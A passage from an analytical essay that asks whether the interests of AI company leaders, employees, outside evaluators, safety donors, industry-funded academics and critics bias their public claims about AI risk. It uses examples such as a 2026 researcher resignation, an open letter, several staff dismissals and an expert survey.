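The five writers said they were working on measurements that could tell their two futures apart in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a particular kind of work. They don't think passing such a threshold would always be enough to bring change, so how quickly the work changed afterwards would be a good test of their claim about outside obstacles. If agents became good enough to run most of an insurance office, the normal technology view would be supported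 if insurers still took fifteen years to reorganise, and cast into doubt if they took two.

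## Do employers, funding and careers shape what experts say?

In the 2023 study, both the sceptics and the worried researchers said they would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. That is sensible only if those people judge the evidence well and have no strong reason to distort what they say about it. Nearly everyone who speaks publicly about AI has something to gain or lose. Company heads need investors, evaluators need access to models, charities need donors and authors need readers. People in this debate tend to notice their opponents' interests much more readily than their own.

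### What a motive can show

A motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. Anthropic had a commercial interest in announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer can check the proof, so nobody needs to consider the company's motives. Motives matter when outsiders can't check the evidence, as with the parts of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted.

The value of someone's word depends on how much more likely they would be to say something if it were true than if it were false:

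new odds = old odds × (chance of saying it if true ÷ chance of saying it if false)

Suppose a listener thinks a technology has a 10% chance of being seriously dangerous (odds of 1 to 9). An executive who profits from warning about it might have an 80% chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't. The executive's warning therefore doubles the odds, raising the listener's estimate to about 18%. An employee who would lose money by speaking might have a 30% chance of giving the same warning if the danger is real and a 3% chance if it isn't. The employee's warning would raise the estimate from 10% to about 53%. The executive's warning is weaker evidence, but it would be uninformative only if he were just as likely to give it when the danger wasn't real.

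### Company leaders

Company leaders benefit when investors believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful. O'Sullivan points out that for decades people have predicted human-level AI within five to 20 years. This range suits companies, O'Sullivan argues, because it is soon enough to justify huge investment now but too distant for anyone to be held accountable for the prediction yet.

AI companies' interest in warning about danger is less clear. A warning suggests that the product is powerful, but it can also frighten customers and encourage lawsuits and regulation. A share offering strengthens both effects, because investors may like to hear that a company's technology will change the world, but few want to hear that the company should stop developing it. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports that Anthropic began going public while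 its co-founder Jack Clark was arguing that a slowdown or temporary pause would be good for the world. OpenAI was also preparing a large offering in August, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

Leaders may also want rules that hurt their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, often by keeping competitors out.

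Rules can favor large companies over small ones because many compliance costs are fixed. If safety assessments cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. But Amodei's plan targets the leading laboratories, which reduces the burden on small firms, and its waiting period would delay whichever company has the strongest model. That company might still accept the delay if its closest rivals had to wait too. Sacks made his career as a technology investor, so it is also fair to ask who gains from his preference for lighter rules.

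A different proposal matches Anthropic's commercial interest more closely. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic calls for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. A crackdown might improve security, but it would also hold back cheaper competitors that learn from Anthropic's models. Anthropic says in the same statement that it has never advocated a ban on models with downloadable weights.

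### Are the warnings marketing?

O'Sullivan makes the broadest charge. He argues that company leaders present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who must build a dangerous technology before someone less responsible does. In his view, this story justifies enormous spending, makes ordinary regulation look trivial, and draws attention away from workers monitored by software and people targeted by automated weapons. He thinks companies' safety teams help by making rapid development look morally justified. As evidence that profit comes first, he cites the events at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman over concerns about his candour, but he returned after staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them.

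Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, made a related charge against critics. He uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks and adds to it. By this argument, anyone who warns that a product could enslave humanity has accepted the seller's claim that it is astonishingly powerful. Vice remarked in its introduction to an interview with Vinsel that people often say a technology could ruin us all when they are selling something.

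*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot work as advertised, applies Vinsel's idea to software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Campaigners who warn that such software could manipulate whole populations imply that it works. Lawmakers might then ban the frightening uses but leave employers free to reject job applicants because of their emotion scores, a serious problem if those scores are meaningless. But Vinsel's idea doesn't establish whether a particular technology works, and emotion-reading software is a poor comparison for language models that solve famous open problems.

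Several replies address leaders' sincerity. Chivers notes that Amodei and Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) adds that it would be odd for think tanks and charities to seek money by studying an obscure and unintuitive subject for many years. That argument was good when the subject was obscure, but it is weaker for people who joined after AI safety had generous donors and well-paid jobs.

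Philosophers have asked whether talk of extinction causes the harm that critics blame on it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes the claim that hype and investment have grown from the claim that warnings about extinction caused the growth. It also argues that these warnings strengthen the case for regulating AI now, since many people who fear extinction also care about present harms. O'Sullivan could reply that regulators have limited time, and he gives examples of rules that focus on the most advanced models. Neither argument measures how much attention the warnings have diverted.

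The usual evidence of insincerity is that leaders keep building what they say might kill everyone. But they might do that even if they mean it. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as agreeing that progress may need to slow, although none can afford to slow down alone. Suppose a company scores the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

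| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 2, though both would prefer to slow down together and score 3. A sincere leader in this position would race while asking governments for rules that bind everyone, but a cynical leader who only wanted publicity or favourable rules might do the same. This behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a leader's sincerity.

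In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suggest that company bosses may be trying to fool people and that AI may also kill everyone, since the two are "not mutually exclusive". They are right that both could be true, so exposing a leader's motives would not settle whether AI is dangerous. That requires other evidence, including testimony from people who gain less by speaking.

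### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer had a reason to talk up the company's value.

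Giving up the shares makes the marketing explanation implausible in his case. It is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he seems unlikely to have planned to profit from damage to Anthropic, because he had criticised both companies. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to skip steps in overseeing its models.

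Some of Anthropic's remaining staff supported Coxon. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Both had more to lose by speaking up than an outsider would. But many people choose safety research because they already fear AI, so the two researchers' agreement is weaker evidence of what the rest of the company thinks.

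Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which made a very similar complaint, had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen by September, partly because most Americans had turned against new data centres. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true claims as well as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was more right than Sharma.

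Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On September 12 he published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Support from rivals makes it harder to explain Amodei's call as a trick to beat them, though he and his rivals could still share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

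### Signing a letter and losing a job

In July, staff at the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one.

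The letter shows that concern goes well beyond a few people who have quit. But the 1,200 signatures weren't all independent judgements, because colleagues talk to each other and read the same internal reports. Signing was also fairly safe for anyone whose boss had signed, and asking their own company to stop training its next model would have taken more courage.

Employees can have incentives both to play down the risks of AI and to stress them. Those who own shares in their company gain if investors expect great things from AI, so they have a reason to talk up its abilities and to say that the company has the risks under control. Loyalty can have a similar effect. Coxon said that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead. At a company with a reputation for caution, however, employees may win respect by sounding worried.

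Employees can also lose money or their jobs for speaking out. In 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares potentially worth millions, according to The Decoder. OpenAI did not dispute that the clauses existed, but said it had never cancelled anyone's shares because they refused to sign. Kokotajlo, who refused, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish.

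In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni said the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Korbak said the stated reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. The three said in a joint letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

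OpenAI publicly defended the firings only after the researchers posted their letter, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), and it gave few details. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because their work was inconvenient. Whatever the reason for the firings, colleagues who saw them may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders, so silence from OpenAI's staff is poor evidence that they are confident.

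Other disputes at OpenAI are just as hard to judge from outside. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* recounts a February Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The company denied disbanding the team, but according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputed that senior staff in different teams now handled different risks.

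### Outside evaluators

Evaluators such as METR don't sell AI models, but they need AI companies' permission to study unreleased ones. A company may refuse further access to an evaluator that embarrasses it, so evaluators have a reason to soften their criticism or accept redactions that hide the most important findings.

The terms of access for outside evaluators improved in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations can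 publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms are much better than the ones METR accepted for its October review of Anthropic's risk report, which the company could have vetoed. But the comparison with bank examiners still overstates evaluators' independence, because a bank can't send its examiners away when it dislikes their findings, whereas an AI company that volunteers access can presumably stop offering it. Evaluators also rely on employees to speak to them frankly, so Korbak's account matters to METR even if OpenAI's explanation is correct.

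Evaluators can also have reasons to sound alarmed. An organisation that tests for dangerous behaviour becomes more important when it finds some, and the people who apply to work there are usually already worried about AI. METR's October review doesn't clearly fit either bias, because the reviewers accepted Anthropic's rating of the risk but criticised the company's argument for it. That is some evidence of independence, though readers can't tell whether access affected the wording.

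### Safety organisations and their donors

Much of the research on catastrophic AI risk depends on a few large donors, many of them connected with effective altruism. O'Sullivan argues that their money shapes what researchers study and has helped set up organisations in universities and policy circles. An organisation that exists to prevent catastrophe would struggle to raise money if it concluded that catastrophe was very unlikely. Even if everyone is honest, donors who fear extinction will tend to fund applicants who fear it too.

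Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described in a 2023 study how this community's ideas spread through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. These channels can reinforce each other. A student might read a forum post about AI risk, get advice on a career in the field, win an essay prize and then take a job at an organisation with the same donors, meeting more people who share the same assumptions at each step. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on the study to argue that this culture drives much of today's AI research and policy.

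The study shows how a community can form and sustain a belief, but not that the belief is wrong. Medical researchers also have advisers, prizes and shared funders. Ahmed and colleagues examined the AI safety community in more depth than any other, so the study can't show whether critics of AI risk are any less clannish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, safety researchers escaped some of academia's burdens but may also have lost some of its strengths. A field especially needs dissenting reviewers when most of its members already agree.

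Career hopes can also make safety researchers less critical of AI companies. O'Sullivan writes that effective altruism encourages its supporters to take jobs in government and major laboratories. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to call its whole strategy reckless. The same community can therefore issue warnings that are too strong while criticising particular companies too gently.

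### Academics with industry money

Universities are not fully independent of the AI industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors don't always name their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

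Companies may get more citations because they fund better researchers or supply more computing power, so the figures don't show that money bought influence. Other studies find closer ties. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research that found that 59% of papers in top journals on AI's ethical and social effects had at least one author with financial links to large technology companies. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language technology, but takes no position on whether the conflicts did harm.

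Funding can distort a field even if every researcher is honest. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose views already suit them and leave them alone to work. Suppose that five researchers think a product is harmful and five think it is safe. A company funds four of those who think it is safe and one of the others. If each funded researcher publishes four papers and each unfunded one publishes a single paper, then

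papers finding it safe: (4 × 4) + (1 × 1) = 17

papers finding it harmful: (1 × 4) + (4 × 1) = 8

The researchers are evenly divided, but 68% of the papers find the product safe.

Statistical choices can have a similar effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study in which people who left Meta's platform became 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. This result was treated as statistically insignificant after a strict correction for testing many results at once. Meta had used a looser standard in research on its products' benefits to well-being, and the same result would have counted as an effect under that standard. Strict corrections are often good practice, but a company that applies them only to harms will make its products look safer than they are.

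Most of this evidence concerns social media and other products, so it doesn't show how industry money affects opinions about superintelligence. The money could also have the opposite effect. O'Sullivan thinks universities seeking industry funding have set up AI safety centres and lent their authority to the companies' story about superintelligence.

Some academics also own companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent article on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies that regulation might affect. Their arguments could still be correct, but policymakers who assumed the five were disinterested professors would have given those arguments too much weight.

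### Critics and their audiences

Sceptics rarely own shares in a leading AI company, but they can have a reputation to protect. Bender and Hanna have a book and a podcast about AI hype, and KQED describes a growing group of critics who say they see through the hype. An author who decides that AI is more capable than she thought may disappoint readers who follow her for her scepticism. Yudkowsky and Soares, who have published a book predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone, could also disappoint readers by changing their minds, as could Narayanan and Kapoor, who are now known for the phrase "normal technology".

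Yann LeCun has a more direct financial interest. His new company's approach will look much better if language models turn out to be a dead end. But he criticised language models for years at Meta, while the company was spending heavily on them. If someone held a view before they profited from it, or when it was awkward for their employer, money probably isn't why they hold it, though it may make the view harder to give up.

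In a 2024 essay summarised in *Start Where the Pain Is* (Critical Studies of Education & Technology), Vinsel also complains that critical academics often study the latest hyped technology before many people use it, and neglect older technologies that are already doing harm. The incentive to follow hype rewards people for writing about AI, whether they praise it or attack it. Academics can also win attention by changing their minds, as Donald Knuth did when Claude solved his problem, so the pressure to be consistent isn't absolute.

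Critics inside companies face harsher pressure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Timnit Gebru, who helped write the "stochastic parrots" paper, after she refused to retract work on the problems of language models. Google said that she had resigned. Her criticism was about bias and other present harms, so people with those concerns can lose a job over their views, as can people worried about superintelligence.

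### Views by career

If employers and careers strongly shaped experts' opinions, people in different jobs should answer the same questions differently. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives each group's average.

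| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
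| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they differed by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Safety researchers scored 1.7 points lower than academics, which is very unlikely to be chance even though there were only about ten of them. Whether people work on safety therefore seems to matter much more than whether they work for a university or a company. But people who fear AI are more likely to choose safety work, so the survey can't show whether the job changed their views.

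Field puts part of the disagreement down to unfamiliarity. About 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Squaring it gives

(−0.23)² ≈ 0.05

so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people. Among experts who knew that idea well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

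Reading about AI safety may make people worried, or people who are already worried may read more about it. Field tested the first explanation by randomly giving participants one of four short texts, three about the dangers of technology and one ordinary news article. Their views hardly changed. A text that takes under five minutes to read is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments to them.

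The sample also has serious weaknesses. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and 24 of the 111 dropped out before the final part. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so they may be more alike than safety researchers in general. The fellowship also funded the study, and because it trains people in AI safety, it has an interest in finding that experts need to learn more about the subject. The answers are still evidence, but a survey with a different funder and a broader sample would be more convincing.

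The LEAP panel is a useful comparison because it is larger and covers more professions. After the panel's first three waves, *Introducing LEAP* reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. If salaries or professional loyalties strongly influenced what people expect from AI, the industry professionals' forecasts should have differed from the others.

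The two results are compatible. LEAP's forecasts were mostly about progress and its effects, while the widest gaps in Field's survey were about danger and control. LEAP also grouped people by profession, which can hide a small number of safety specialists among the computer scientists. And its participants made their forecasts for a research project, where people have less reason to please an employer or an audience than in a speech. Incentives may therefore affect what experts say in public, and which experts get heard, more than what they privately expect. Neither study tested company leaders as a separate group, although they have the most money at stake and the public hears their predictions most often.
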